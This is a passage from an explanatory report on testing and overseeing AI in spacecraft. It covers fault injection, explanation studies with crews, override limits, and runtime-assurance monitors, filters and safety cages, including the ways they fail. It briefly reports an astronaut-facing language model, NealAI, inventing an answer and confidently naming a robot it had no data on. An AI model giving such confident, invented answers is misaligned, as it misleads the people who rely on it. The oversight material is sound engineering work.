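Some faults would make any controller fail. To judge a neural network fairly, engineers can inject the same fault while a conventional controller flies the simulated vehicle. If both fail, the spacecraft probably needs another reaction wheel or thruster, but if only the network fails, the problem lies in its training or design.

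### Pictures unlike the training set

An out-of-distribution input can reach a network even when all the hardware works. Orion's hand-written optical navigation software again gives a useful standard. About 40 percent of its test images were off-nominal, and Prokop and colleagues report that the engineers allowed no output outside the specification, so the software had to return no measurement when it could not measure an image accurately enough.

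Testing a learned system on unfamiliar inputs is harder because engineers first have to decide what counts as unfamiliar. For docking, they can train a network on computer-generated images and test it on photographs of a mock-up under bright lamps. This changes the lighting and camera noise, but engineers still know the true position. For landing, they can leave one type of terrain, such as ice, out of the training set and use it only for testing.

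Engineers can also add a detector that flags unfamiliar pictures. One common type compares the network's internal activity with the activity that the training pictures produced, and flags the picture if the difference exceeds a threshold. As with an abort trigger, a stricter threshold catches more bad answers but also discards more good ones.

The limits for DIMES, the Mars landing aid, show how good such a detector might have to be. If a landing network is wrong on 2 percent of pictures, and engineers accept at most 0.1 percent wrong answers and 10 percent missing ones, the detector must catch at least 95 percent of the wrong answers while discarding no more than about 8 percent of the right ones.

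The detector must catch 59 out of 59 wrong answers to support the 95 percent figure with 95 percent confidence, according to the zero-failure formula. The network would produce that many wrong answers in about 2,950 random pictures. But if glare caused all 59, the test would not show how the detector handles dust.

A detector that flags unfamiliar pictures can also miss wrong answers and flag correct ones. A network may correctly measure a crater on a moon that was not in its training images, and it may get the angle of an ordinary-looking slope wrong. Engineers therefore need to count how many wrong answers the detector catches, as well as how many unfamiliar pictures it flags.

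### AI that diagnoses faults

AI can also diagnose faults. One way is to compare the spacecraft's behavior with a model of how it should behave. If the solar panels supply 100 watts and the equipment uses 80, the battery should be charging at about 20 watts. If it is charging at 5, then 15 watts are unaccounted for, and the program can detect that without a rule for the particular fault. To identify the cause, it needs a model of what each possible fault would do.

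Stottler Henke's *Dis-MAESTRO* describes fault-diagnosis software that monitored the power system of a small satellite on board the International Space Station for 18 months from February 2022. The company says the software detected and diagnosed faults. This is real operating experience, but the developer reported the results itself, and a count of correct diagnoses means little without the number of missed faults and false alarms.

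HelioSwarm, a planned NASA mission with one hub spacecraft and eight small satellites, is an example from the design stage. NASA's August 2026 article *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* explains that engineers often add fault management after designing the rest of a spacecraft, and that separate teams may work from inconsistent models. For HelioSwarm, the company Qualtech Systems described the subsystems and main requirements in SysML v2, a standard language for design models, and its software converted the description into a model of how the mission could fail.

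The software used this model to produce two standard analyses. A failure modes and effects analysis lists the ways each component can fail and what would happen as a result. A fault tree traces an unwanted result, such as the loss of radio contact, back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The software also recommended where to place sensors.

When the design changes, engineers can regenerate the failure analyses from the design model instead of revising them by hand. This would also help with AI components, since a project has to know which faults to inject. But NASA doesn't report how many failure modes the analyses list or compare them with a list that specialists made independently. The demonstration therefore shows that the model can be converted into analyses, but not that the list of failure modes is complete. Any connection the designers left out of the model would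 also be missing from the analyses.

Engineers can test a model of a design before building anything. The abstract of a paper from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory describes how researchers modelled part of the fault protection for SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture. They injected faults into the model and used model checking to verify its logic.

### Faults that nobody listed

Developers often use injected faults both to train a diagnosis system and to test it. Antaris, which makes satellite simulation software, says in a press release that it did this with AI models that detect, classify and respond to faults. If the same people choose both the training and the test faults, a high score shows that the system recognises the kinds of fault they thought of.

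The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Selects PiLogic to Advance Spacecraft Fault Detection with Exact AI* reports PiLogic's claim that its system gives each diagnosis a probability and flags failures that nobody predicted. NASA has given the company a six-month award to develop the system for power, temperature and attitude control. Engineers can test the probabilities by checking whether about nine in ten of the diagnoses rated at 90 percent are correct. No similar count is possible for unpredicted failures, because engineers have no list of them.

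Conventional fault management partly avoids the problem by monitoring effects, so a check for slow turning works even if nobody listed the cause. Johnson and colleagues extend this to anomaly detection, which looks for any departure from expected behaviour, but they note that engineers can hardly estimate the probability of events that no analysis predicted. If a fault has no detectable effect until it is too late for any monitor to help, they count it against the safety of the whole system.

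Searches in simulation can find unexpected combinations of faults, but only faults that someone has built into the simulator. Ma and Bloom used a stricter test for radiation damage. They trained their network with whole blocks of weights missing or reversed, then tested it with individual bursts of flipped bits, so that it could not learn the test's kind of damage during training.

Engineers could do the same with other faults. With ten known kinds, they could train a diagnosis system on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each kind had been left out once. Even if the system detected all ten, the zero-failure formula would only rule out miss rates above 26 percent for new kinds of fault. That figure also assumes that unforeseen faults resemble known ones.

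## Experiments with people: explanations and crew oversight

When an AI system gives a crew a diagnosis, the crew has to decide whether to act on it, sometimes without help from Earth. An explanation might help the crew follow good advice and reject bad advice, but it might also make bad advice more convincing. Only experiments with people can show which effect is larger.

### Explanations for engineers, controllers and crews

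What an explanation has to contain depends on who uses it and how much time they have.

| User | Time | What the explanation must contain | How to check it against the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers finding faults before flight | Weeks | The inputs that led to an output, in enough detail for a repair | Change those inputs and see whether the output changes |
| Controllers reviewing a decision afterwards | Hours or days | The data the software had, the options it rejected and the reasons | Rerun the same version on the same data with one reason removed |
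| A crew deciding whether to follow advice | Minutes | The advice, its chance of being right and evidence the crew can check | Change the evidence and see whether the advice changes |

The checks in the last column test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what produced the output. An explanation can be convincing but unfaithful. For example, if a crew asks a language model why it identified a pump as the cause of a fault, the model may write a sensible paragraph about pumps that has little to do with how it reached the answer. Faithful explanations can also describe bad reasoning, which engineers want to find before a flight.

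The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites the standard that people who oversee an AI system should be able to understand its intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. A crew with only a few minutes can't read explanations of all four, so designers have to choose what to leave out.

### Why an activity is missing from a rover's day

Controllers of the Perseverance rover schedule its day with a ground program called Copilot. According to Yelamanchili (2021), they use a second program, Crosscheck, to see why Copilot left out an activity.

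Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, explain that Copilot places activities in order of priority and never moves one afterwards. The rover's onboard planner works the same way because its processor is too slow to try alternatives. An activity may therefore not fit because of others that Copilot placed earlier.

Crosscheck first finds the point in the priority list at which the activity stopped fitting. It reruns the scheduler with only the top half of the higher-priority activities in place. If the activity fits, the obstacle is in the bottom half; otherwise, it is in the top half. Crosscheck keeps halving the list, so it needs only about seven runs for 100 activities.

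It then works out which times each constraint allows and combines the constraints until no suitable time remains. Suppose an activity needs the rover's arm for 30 minutes:

| Constraints | Times allowed | Is there a free half hour? |
|---|---|---|
| A: the activity's permitted hours | 10:00–12:00 | Yes |
| B: an earlier activity has finished | From 11:00 | Yes |
| C: the arm is free | Until 11:15 and from 13:00 | Yes |
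| A and B | 11:00–12:00 | Yes |
| A and C | 10:00–11:15 | Yes |
| B and C | 11:00–11:15 and from 13:00 | Yes |
| A, B and C | 11:00–11:15 | No |

These constraints conflict only when all three apply. The planners can now extend the permitted hours, move the earlier activity or free the arm. Crosscheck compares seven types of constraint in this way, giving 127 possible combinations. In realistic plans, no conflict has involved more than three types.

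These explanations are largely faithful because Crosscheck gets them by running the scheduler itself. Planners can also test an explanation by changing a constraint and running Copilot again. But when energy runs short, Crosscheck lists every activity that used energy earlier, including those from before the battery last filled up, which can't have caused the shortage.

Before the landing, the rover's science planners tried Crosscheck in weekly sessions. In most cases they could tell from its notes what to change, although some of its terms were unfamiliar to people without a scheduling background. This feedback from the intended users is encouraging, but the sessions included no controlled comparison with planners who lacked the tool.

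### Which reading gave the fault away?

A trained network has no list of constraints that engineers can remove one at a time, but they can use feature attribution to estimate how much each input contributed to an output. LIME, a common method, makes many altered copies of the input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum to these outputs, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. The largest weights mark the readings that contributed most to the original output.

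SHAP, another common method, measures how much the output changes when a reading becomes available, averaged over every order in which the readings could arrive. Suppose a model looks for thruster faults using the commanded thrust and the measured force, and SHAP fills in any missing reading with its usual value:

| Readings available | Model's probability of a fault |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
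| Command only | 20% |
| Force only | 40% |
| Both | 90% |

The command adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 30. The force adds 30 if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, an average of 50. The two contributions account for the full rise from 10 to 90 percent. With 20 readings there are over a million combinations, but models built from decision trees allow a shortcut.

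In *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*, Narayan and Martin tested both methods on a simulated spacecraft with six thrusters and three reaction wheels. They weakened the actuators along one axis, trained a tree-based model to detect the fault, and checked whether the explanations pointed to the right readings.

| Simulated task | LIME ranked a right reading first | SHAP ranked a right reading first |
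|---|---|---|
| Turning in orbit | 45% | 41% |
| Approaching another spacecraft from a fixed start | 36% | 49% |
| Approaching from random starts | 27% | 32% |

These rates are low for a crew that has time to check only one component. The turning task had only six torque readings, two of them right, so even a random ranking would put a right one first at least a third of the time. The results look better if the crew can check three readings. For the approach from random starts, LIME had a right reading among its top three 60 percent of the time and SHAP 64 percent.

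Both methods generally did worse when faults were subtle, many readings were irrelevant or the detection model was poor. Narayan and Martin explained only the faults the model had correctly detected, so the results don't show what a crew would see after a false alarm.

They also scored each explanation against the real fault, not the model's reasoning. A weak thruster on one axis can make the spacecraft drift along another, and the model may have learned to detect the drift. An explanation that named the drift would then describe the model's reasoning faithfully but get a low score. Engineers could check whether the model relies on the drift by resetting the drift reading to its usual value and seeing whether the alarm disappears.

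### Daphne in the laboratory and in a sealed habitat

Researchers at Texas A&M University have tested an assistant called Daphne with people handling simulated spacecraft faults. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Wong and Diaz-Artiles, 2022) describes the work as a four-year, NASA-funded project for missions on which crews may be unable to reach mission control. Daphne monitors life-support readings such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels. If one leaves its normal range, Daphne alerts the crew, suggests causes and shows the repair procedure.

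In the laboratory study, 12 people each dealt with five anomalies using Daphne and five without it. They worked in a virtual model of HERA, a sealed habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center, and followed HERA's real procedures (Josan, 2022, *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*). Josan, Dutta and Abbott (2024) report that with Daphne the participants resolved more anomalies in less time and had a lower mental workload. Their overall awareness of the situation did not change significantly, although their understanding of the situation improved.

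The researchers got a different result in HERA itself, where eight crews of four, including engineers and pilots, each lived for 45 days. Texas A&M Engineering reports that Daphne did not significantly change how long the crews took to resolve anomalies. Daniel Selva, who leads the project, attributes part of the difference between the laboratory and HERA results to training and experience, since the laboratory participants were graduate students.

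A flight crew would resemble the HERA crews more than the students, so the HERA result deserves more weight. With 32 participants, the HERA study could have missed a modest benefit from Daphne for experts. But a project team that relied on the laboratory result alone would probably expect too much from the assistant.

The students did not clearly trust Daphne more than the HERA crews did. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports average trust scores of 30.7 for the students in the laboratory and 26.0 for 16 HERA crew members working alone. The difference of 4.7 points has a standard error of about 4.1, so chance could easily explain it. The HERA crew members averaged 30.6 when they worked in groups.

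### Do Daphne's explanations help?

In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) divided 30 people into three groups that used a highly accurate, moderately accurate or inaccurate version of an AI agent. Everyone completed one session with explanations and one without. Participants performed better with explanations and had more trust, confidence and awareness of the situation.

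The agent's accuracy affected how well people performed but had no significant effect on how much they trusted it. This is worrying because people who can't tell when advice is poor have little reason to reject it. However, the evidence is limited because each group had only about ten people, so a comparison of two groups would reliably detect only a very large difference, of roughly 1.3 standard deviations.

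The team's next experiment dealt with uncertain diagnoses. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) compared a basic explanation, which described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, with an advanced one that gave numbers and detailed justifications. People did worse when uncertainty was high, but the advanced explanations were particularly helpful in those cases. Because the advanced version added both numbers and justifications, the experiment can't show which of them helped. This matters for a crew with little time, since a number is much quicker to read than a justification.

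### More trust without better decisions

Studies outside spaceflight give mixed results. Charles River Analytics tested its own explanation system on 22 people who were classifying pedestrians with the help of machine learning. The explanations increased trust and acceptance but did not make the participants' predictions more accurate. The lack of improvement in accuracy is more credible because a developer has little reason to publish a disappointing result about its own product.

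*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) reports a study of 28 clinicians involved in diagnosing breast cancer, in which more detailed explanations did not always improve trust or diagnosis. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) states the opposite conclusion in its title. The effect probably depends on the task and on what people can check for themselves. For instance, an outline around a suspicious patch on an X-ray directs a doctor to something visible, whereas a list of sensor weights may not.

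Better accuracy can also hide over-reliance. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 experiment in which non-experts judged whether pictures of moles showed cancer. Every type of explanation made them more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Explanations from a language model were especially persuasive. People who improve by deferring will also follow the system when it is wrong, so their accuracy depends on the system's.

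Some experiments can't show whether people would reject wrong AI advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that doctors were most accurate when the advice came with marks on the image, and that doctors who weren't specialists in the task benefited considerably. But all the advice in that experiment was correct.

A test for a spacecraft crew needs to include some wrong advice from the AI system, and to count separately how often people follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice. Collecting enough cases is slow at realistic error rates because wrong advice is rare. If 12 people each receive five pieces of advice from a system that is right 90 percent of the time, about six of the 60 pieces will be wrong. Researchers can add more wrong advice, but participants who notice many mistakes may become more suspicious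 than a crew would be in flight.

### When can a crew override the system?

NASA's human-rating requirements have long called for crews to be able to monitor and control their vehicle where safety depends on it. Crews must also be able to override automation manually, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. Anderson and Simske (2025) go further in their conference presentation, *Robust Testing and Simulation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Systems in Spacecraft Operations*, and argue that humans should always be able to override the system and should have the final say.

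The exception in NASA's rule is sensible because taking over partway through a landing burn could be more dangerous than letting the computer finish. More generally, an override protects a crew only if they have the time, independent information and skill to choose a better action.

Schiaparelli carried no crew, but its landing shows how little time a crew might have to intervene. They would have had five seconds between the failed check and the software's use of the radar data to notice the warning, work out that the orientation estimate was wrong and take control. If their displays had used the same estimate, they would have seen the same false altitude. A separate instrument or a view of the horizon would have helped them more than a detailed explanation based on the faulty data.

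Skill is a harder problem because the people who benefit most from an assistant may be the least able to notice its mistakes. The students gained more from Daphne than the HERA crews did, and the non-experts who judged moles improved largely by deferring to the AI. An astronaut with little medical training could likewise benefit from an assistant during a medical emergency but be unable to notice its mistakes.

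An override can even make the results worse. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them right. A crew that follows them all takes the right action 900 times. Now suppose that the crew catches half of the 100 mistakes and finds the right action each time, but also rejects some good advice and then takes a wrong action:

| What the crew does | Right actions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
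| Follows everything | 900 |
| Catches half the mistakes and rejects 2% of good advice | 932 |
| Catches half the mistakes and rejects 10% of good advice | 860 |

The override helps only if the crew rejects fewer than 50 of the 900 good recommendations, or about 5.6 percent. With an assistant that is right 99 percent of the time, the limit falls to 5 in 990, or about 0.5 percent. The crew must therefore be more selective when the assistant is more accurate. These limits apply if all mistakes are equally serious. An override that prevents one fatal action may still be worthwhile even if it causes many minor errors.

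### A language model answers an astronaut

Astronauts on the International Space Station have tried AI assistants. An early one, CIMON, used a rule-based system from IBM to help with structured tasks. *NealAI* (Knestel, Mayershofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer assistant based on a language model. In July 2025 a crew member on the station used it while commanding four robots in an artificial Martian landscape in Germany.

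NealAI sorts each question into one of five categories, retrieves information for that category and writes an answer. For a question about a robot's actions, it can look up what the robot can currently do. The language model ran on the ground and took 4.5 seconds on average. Its computer had two 48-gigabyte graphics cards and far more computing power than a processor like Perseverance's.

The developers also tested NealAI with simulated robots, and one developer judged 387 answers. An answer counted as correct if it was relevant and contained nothing invented.

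| Answers judged | Correct |
|---|---|
| All answers | 76% |
| NealAI chose the right source of information | 86% |
| NealAI chose the wrong source | 43% |
| Wrong source, question about the control screen | 5% |

If a crew member needed five answers and each had an independent 76 percent chance of being correct, all five would be correct only about 25 percent of the time. Some wrong answers might be harmless, but Knestel and colleagues did not grade them by their consequences.

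The astronaut first asked about five prepared topics and received accurate answers. When the astronaut then asked their own questions, including which robot was fastest, NealAI incorrectly named one of the four-legged robots. It also made up an answer about realigning part of the display. Yet when the astronaut asked how fast the four-legged robot could move, NealAI correctly replied that it did not have that information. It had therefore named that robot as the fastest without having data on its speed, and the answer gave the astronaut no warning of this.

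Giving NealAI more information helped it categorise some types of question but made it worse at others. When the developers included details of the selected robot and its available actions, its accuracy rose from 48 to 74 percent on questions about specific actions but fell from 90 to 71 percent on questions about steering the robots by hand. Engineers who change a model's input therefore have to retest every type of question, not only the type they wanted to improve.

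The astronaut rated NealAI's knowledge of the mission at 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. This is one person's opinion, and the trial did not compare work with and without the assistant. It also did not test whether an astronaut would reject a dangerous answer during an emergency.

AI medical assistants would need even more careful tests. *Trust Calibration in Human Autonomous System Interaction*, a thesis on medical AI, warns that a language model might score 87 percent on the US medical licensing examination and still give confident wrong diagnoses in unusual cases. Examination questions supply the symptoms and test results, whereas an astronaut would have to collect them, perhaps with little medical training. In a realistic test, crew members would examine simulated patients without live help from Earth, and researchers would count harmful treatments as well as correct diagnoses.

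### Is performance more important than explanation?

Engineers who care mainly about performance can argue that a crew should prefer an unexplained diagnosis that is right 99 times in 100 to a well-explained one that is right 80 times. The studies in which explanations raised trust without improving decisions support this argument. A persuasive but wrong reason to override good advice can also do more harm than good. On this view, a project should use its limited test time to measure results.

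I think this argument is right about the crew's explanations when the tests cover the conditions of the flight. But a figure of 99 percent is little evidence of how the system will handle a fault or a landscape that the tests left out. In those cases, evidence that the crew can check may be the only sign that the advice is wrong. However, the results for LIME and SHAP suggest that attribution methods also become less reliable when faults are subtle and the underlying model performs poorly.

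Engineers have a stronger reason to want explanations before launch, because they have time to test whether an explanation is faithful and can use it to repair the system. Orion's engineers would have learned from accuracy figures alone that their Earth measurements were off, but not that the assumed height of the atmosphere was the cause.

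## Monitoring in flight: runtime assurance and shadow mode

An astronaut who can override an AI system is a safeguard during flight. But a probe has no astronaut, and even a crew may have only seconds to react, so engineers can assign a similar job to a small program. In this approach, called runtime assurance, the trusted program checks a less trusted controller's commands and blocks, alters or replaces unsafe ones.

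In 2026 no verification tool could show that the network in the docking benchmark always obeys its speed limit. A short hand-written function could compare the spacecraft's speed with the limit during the flight and correct the thrust when necessary. Before launch, engineers would then have to prove that this function works, but would not have to predict everything the network might do. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) applies this idea to deep-space guidance. Its design puts a learned system inside a verified shield, because learned systems cope better with the unexpected than hand-written rules do but are harder to certify.

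The shield only limits the harm a controller can do. A satellite that always keeps its camera away from the Sun may still never photograph anything useful, so engineers also need tests of how well the controller does its job.

### Switching to a backup

The simplest arrangement has a primary controller, a backup controller and a monitor that switches between them. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two kinds of backup. A recovery backup only prevents a particular harm, for example by turning the solar panels towards the Sun and contacting Earth. A reversionary backup can also complete the mission, usually with a simpler controller that engineers trust more.

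The Astrobee robot switched from its trained network to its standard controller during its failed docking on the International Space Station.

The monitor has to switch to the backup early enough for the backup to work. An explicit monitor checks a formula, such as whether the Sun is at least 45 degrees from a sensor's line of sight. An implicit monitor projects the vehicle's path forward and checks whether it will stay within the limits. Implicit monitors are useful when engineers can't write a formula for every dangerous situation, but their predictions depend on a model of the vehicle, which may contain the same mistakes as the simulator.

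### Filtering a command

A filter leaves the network in control and changes only as much of a command as safety requires. Suppose a spacecraft must stay at least 100 metres from a target. Its distance is *x*, and the network commands a velocity *u*, which is negative when the spacecraft approaches. The filter enforces this rule:

*u* ≥ −*a*(*x* − 100)

With *a* = 0.01 per second and *x* = 120 metres, the limit is −0.01 × 20 = −0.2 metres per second. If the network outputs −0.5, the filter sends −0.2 instead. It would pass an output of −0.1 unchanged.

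| Distance | Requested velocity | Limit on *u* | Velocity the filter sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 m | −0.5 m/s | −0.6 m/s | −0.5 m/s |
| 120 m | −0.5 m/s | −0.2 m/s | −0.2 m/s |
| 120 m | −0.1 m/s | −0.2 m/s | −0.1 m/s |
| 100 m | −0.5 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 90 m | −0.5 m/s | +0.1 m/s | +0.1 m/s |

The last row shows that the filter would push the spacecraft back out if it somehow got inside the limit.

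The rule works because the permitted speed shrinks with the remaining margin. If the network keeps requesting −0.5, the margin after *t* seconds is

*x* − 100 = 20*e*^(−0.01*t*)

This is 7.4 metres after 100 seconds and 1 metre after 300 seconds, but it never reaches zero. Without the filter, the spacecraft would cross the limit after 40 seconds. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, so it holds however badly the network is trained.

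Engineers still have to choose *a*. A value of 0.1 would let the spacecraft approach at 0.5 metres per second until it was 105 metres away, leaving less time to correct an error. A very small value would slow the spacecraft long before there was any danger.

With several limits and directions of motion, the filter looks for the permitted command closest to the one the network requested:

minimise |*u* − *u*(requested)|², subject to all the safety rules

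Hobbs and colleagues note that the filter can satisfy several constraints at once, whereas a switching system usually handles only one or a few. But the filter needs access to the right commands. In their satellite study, the network chose orientations and another system turned the satellite. A filter acting on orientation commands can't directly limit torque or turning speed, and it tends to intervene unnecessarily.

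### When the network commands thrust

The example assumes that the spacecraft can change its velocity immediately. A real one has to fire its thrusters and slow down gradually. If it approaches at speed *v* and can brake at *A* metres per second squared, its stopping distance, ignoring orbital forces, is

*v*² / (2*A*)

Suppose it is 120 metres away and already approaching at 0.5 metres per second when the filter orders full braking.

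| Braking ability *A* | Stopping distance | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m/s² | 12.5 m | 107.5 m |
| 0.005 m/s² | 25 m | 95 m |
| 0.0025 m/s² | 50 m | 70 m |

In the last two cases, the filter acts too late. It therefore has to consider speed as well as distance, and keep the stopping distance within the remaining margin:

*v*² / (2*A*) ≤ *x* − 100

With *A* = 0.005 and a speed of 0.5, braking must begin at 125 metres. But if a failed thruster has halved the braking ability and the filter still uses the old value, the spacecraft will start braking at 125 metres and stop at 75. The filter's proof holds only for a healthy spacecraft. Engineers need to inject faults when they test the filter, as they do for the network, and fault management has to update the filter with the vehicle's remaining capabilities.

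### The European safety cage

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) recommends a broader version of this approach. ECSS is a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry to develop common standards. The handbook's "safety cage" is a set of rules meant to block every path from a safe state to a catastrophic one. The rules act in the states between the two, where something has gone wrong but the system can still recover. For example, a component may be hotter than recommended but not yet hot enough to cause serious harm.

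Each rule combines a condition with a scripted response. The response can prevent a change, such as a rise in pressure above the limit of a propulsion pipe, or force one, such as a manoeuvre away from another spacecraft. Engineers derive the rules from a failure analysis. For each serious failure, they look for the response that could stop it while restricting the AI system least. The cage must be tight enough to block dangerous outputs but loose enough for the AI system to do useful work.

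The handbook's main example is a network that estimates a lunar lander's altitude to decide when to fire the engine. Firing too late could destroy the lander, but firing too early mainly wastes fuel. The designers could run a conventional program alongside the network and compare their estimates, and could also check whether the sensor data resemble the training data. If the estimates disagree, a referee function could favour the conventional program's estimate, giving it more weight as the lander nears the ground.

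Schiaparelli shows why these rules need care. Its altitude estimate was far too low, and the software switched off the thrusters 3.7 kilometres above the ground. A designer might tell the software to trust whichever altitude estimate is lower so that the engine doesn't start too late, but the same rule could shut the engine off too early.

ECSS also advises engineers not to "mitigate ML with more ML". A second network may fail on the same unfamiliar images as the first, and engineers would have to verify it too. For some critical functions, the handbook suggests that the cage and the network share as little hardware as possible, including power and memory. Otherwise a single fault, such as radiation damage, could disable both.

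ECSS expects that better verification methods will eventually let some AI functions run without a safety cage. The unsolved docking benchmark suggests that this is still some way off for controllers, even those with only a few inputs.

### A watchdog on a satellite

A guardrail acts on commands or on the vehicle's state. A watchdog is instead meant to predict when the AI system will perform poorly, so that a backup or an operator can take over in time.

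Hobbs and colleagues tested a monitor called BetterNet with the neural network that pointed their small satellite. BetterNet is a statistical model, fitted to simulated flights, that uses the values passing between the network's neurons to estimate the probability that the satellite will meet both its pointing requirement and its Sun limit.

On data from the real flight, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. An alarm would probably have given less warning, because the prediction would have taken some time to fall to the alarm's threshold.

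The result shows that a watchdog fitted in simulation can work on data from a real satellite, but it comes from one scenario. BetterNet also scores how unusual a situation is. That score stayed low throughout, which means the flight resembled the simulated ones, so the test does not show whether the score would rise in an unfamiliar situation, where a deep-space mission would need it most. Engineers also cannot estimate from a single event how often the watchdog would raise false alarms or miss failures.

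This event was also fairly easy to foresee. Once the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the assigned direction, the sensor can't both point within 30 degrees of that direction and stay at least 45 degrees from the Sun, since 30 + 15 = 45. Engineers can calculate the Sun's path in advance, so a few lines of ordinary code might have given a similar warning. A harder test would be a failure that no simple formula predicts, such as one caused by a sticking reaction wheel.

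Hobbs and colleagues left the full guardrail results to a later paper. AFRL, describing what appears to be the same flight, says that both the watchdog and the guardrails ran in shadow mode, meaning their responses were recorded but could not affect the satellite. The flight is therefore evidence that the network could control the satellite, but not that the guardrails could have protected it from a mistake.

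### Shadow mode on the Falcon 9

Shadow mode lets engineers see what a new system would do in real conditions without relying on it. A well-documented example is the automated flight termination system on SpaceX's Falcon 9, which destroys the rocket if it strays from its safe path, to protect people on the ground. Range-safety staff used to decide when to do this, but a rocket can become dangerous faster than people can react.

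Prokop and colleagues explain that NASA, the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA developed the core software, and SpaceX added a layer for its own rocket. The software follows configurable rules based on those that human safety officers already used. Engineers tested it on small research rockets, then ran it in shadow mode on thirteen Falcon 9 flights before it first served as the primary system on 19 February 2017.

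Its target was 99.9 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence. Thirteen flights alone come nowhere near this. If all thirteen were clean, the zero-failure formula would put the failure probability only below

1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

or 21 percent, whereas the target requires 2,995 clean trials. Most of the evidence therefore had to come from elsewhere, such as ground tests and analysis of the rules, which people can read. A neural network with the same thirteen flights would have a weaker case, because reviewers could not read its rules.

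The flights also tested the shadow system for false alarms better than for missed failures, because a flight that stays on course can show only whether the system would have destroyed a healthy rocket. Engineers have to simulate stray rockets to learn whether the system would stop them.

The hardware involves the same trade-off. The system has two redundant units, and either can end the flight. This makes it less likely that a dangerous rocket will keep flying, but it also means that either unit could issue a false command. The designers therefore also required that no single fault could trigger the termination command by mistake.

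Shadow mode suits flight termination unusually well because the system makes only one decision that matters, and that decision ends the flight. A controller makes many decisions, and each affects what happens next. In shadow mode, the vehicle follows commands from another source, so the test, like replaying a recording, can't show how the controller's own decisions would have changed the flight.

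### AstroForge's Solo

The asteroid-mining company AstroForge plans to use shadow mode for a much broader task. Wall (2026) reports in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* that the company's autonomy system, Solo, will first run in shadow mode on a spacecraft called DeepSpace-2. On a later mission, Autonomy-1, Solo is supposed to do everything after separation from the rocket without any commands from the ground.

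Solo has not yet had its shadow test. AstroForge's mission page, *DeepSpace-2*, describes a 200-kilogram spacecraft that will fly past an asteroid and photograph it, and lists a launch in the last quarter of 2026. But DeepSpace-2 is booked to share a launch with IM-3, a Moon lander built by Intuitive Machines. According to Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026), NASA's schedule now lists IM-3 for early 2027. In its results of 12 November, Intuitive Machines (2026) said it planned to launch its first lunar satellite in March or April and mentioned IM-3 in the same sentence.

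If DeepSpace-2 launches in the spring and Autonomy-1 still flies in 2027, AstroForge will have less than a year of shadow data from one spacecraft. Those data could reveal slow calculations, misread sensors and obviously bad decisions. They would be less informative about a whole mission under Solo's control. Suppose Solo agrees with the human controllers on 99 percent of its decisions, and a mission needs 200 of them. The chance of agreeing on all 200 is

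0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or 13 percent. In the other 87 percent of cases, Solo would at some point have put the spacecraft in a different state from the one in the record. To estimate what would have followed, engineers could take the spacecraft's state at each disagreement, load it into a simulator and let Solo continue from there.

### When there is no safe state

Runtime assurance works best when the vehicle can stop and wait. A satellite can usually turn its panels to the Sun, and a robot inside a space station can hold its position. A lander can't pause on the way down, and a probe that switches off its engine while braking into orbit will fly past the planet.

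In these cases, a recovery backup is not enough, and the spacecraft needs a second controller that can finish the manoeuvre from whatever situation the first one has created. Switching controllers also takes time. If a lunar lander loses thrust for two seconds while its backup starts, the Moon's gravity adds about 3.2 metres per second to its descent speed. That might not matter at 5 kilometres, but it could destroy the lander just above the ground. ECSS warns that a move from an unsafe state to a safe one can pass through other unsafe states.

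The case for using a network at all also depends on having a capable backup. If a conventional controller can land safely, designers can use a network to land more precisely and still fall back on the controller. DIMES, the landing aid on the 2004 Mars rovers, worked this way, because the lander could manage without its output. If only the network can land the vehicle, a monitor cannot make up for weak evidence about the network, because even when it correctly detects a failure, no useful response may be available. Schiaparelli's designers faced a version of this problem with the suspect radar data.

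### Sensors that the monitor shares

A filter that receives a false measurement will enforce the wrong limit. Suppose the spacecraft in the earlier example has a sensor that reads 15 metres too high. The filter will let the spacecraft approach until the sensor reads 100 metres, when the true distance is 85. Engineers can move the limit out to 115 metres if they know how large the error might be, but they are often uncertain about that.

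Extra copies of the same sensor help if one breaks, but not if all of them have the same weakness. If Schiaparelli had carried three identical rotation sensors, all three would probably have exceeded their range during the same swing, and a vote among them would have confirmed the wrong answer. ECSS suggests adding a camera to a lander that measures altitude with a laser. Another of its examples uses temperature sensors to check a network that chooses the angle of the solar panels. The sensors show only roughly which side of the spacecraft faces the Sun, but they rely on a different physical effect.

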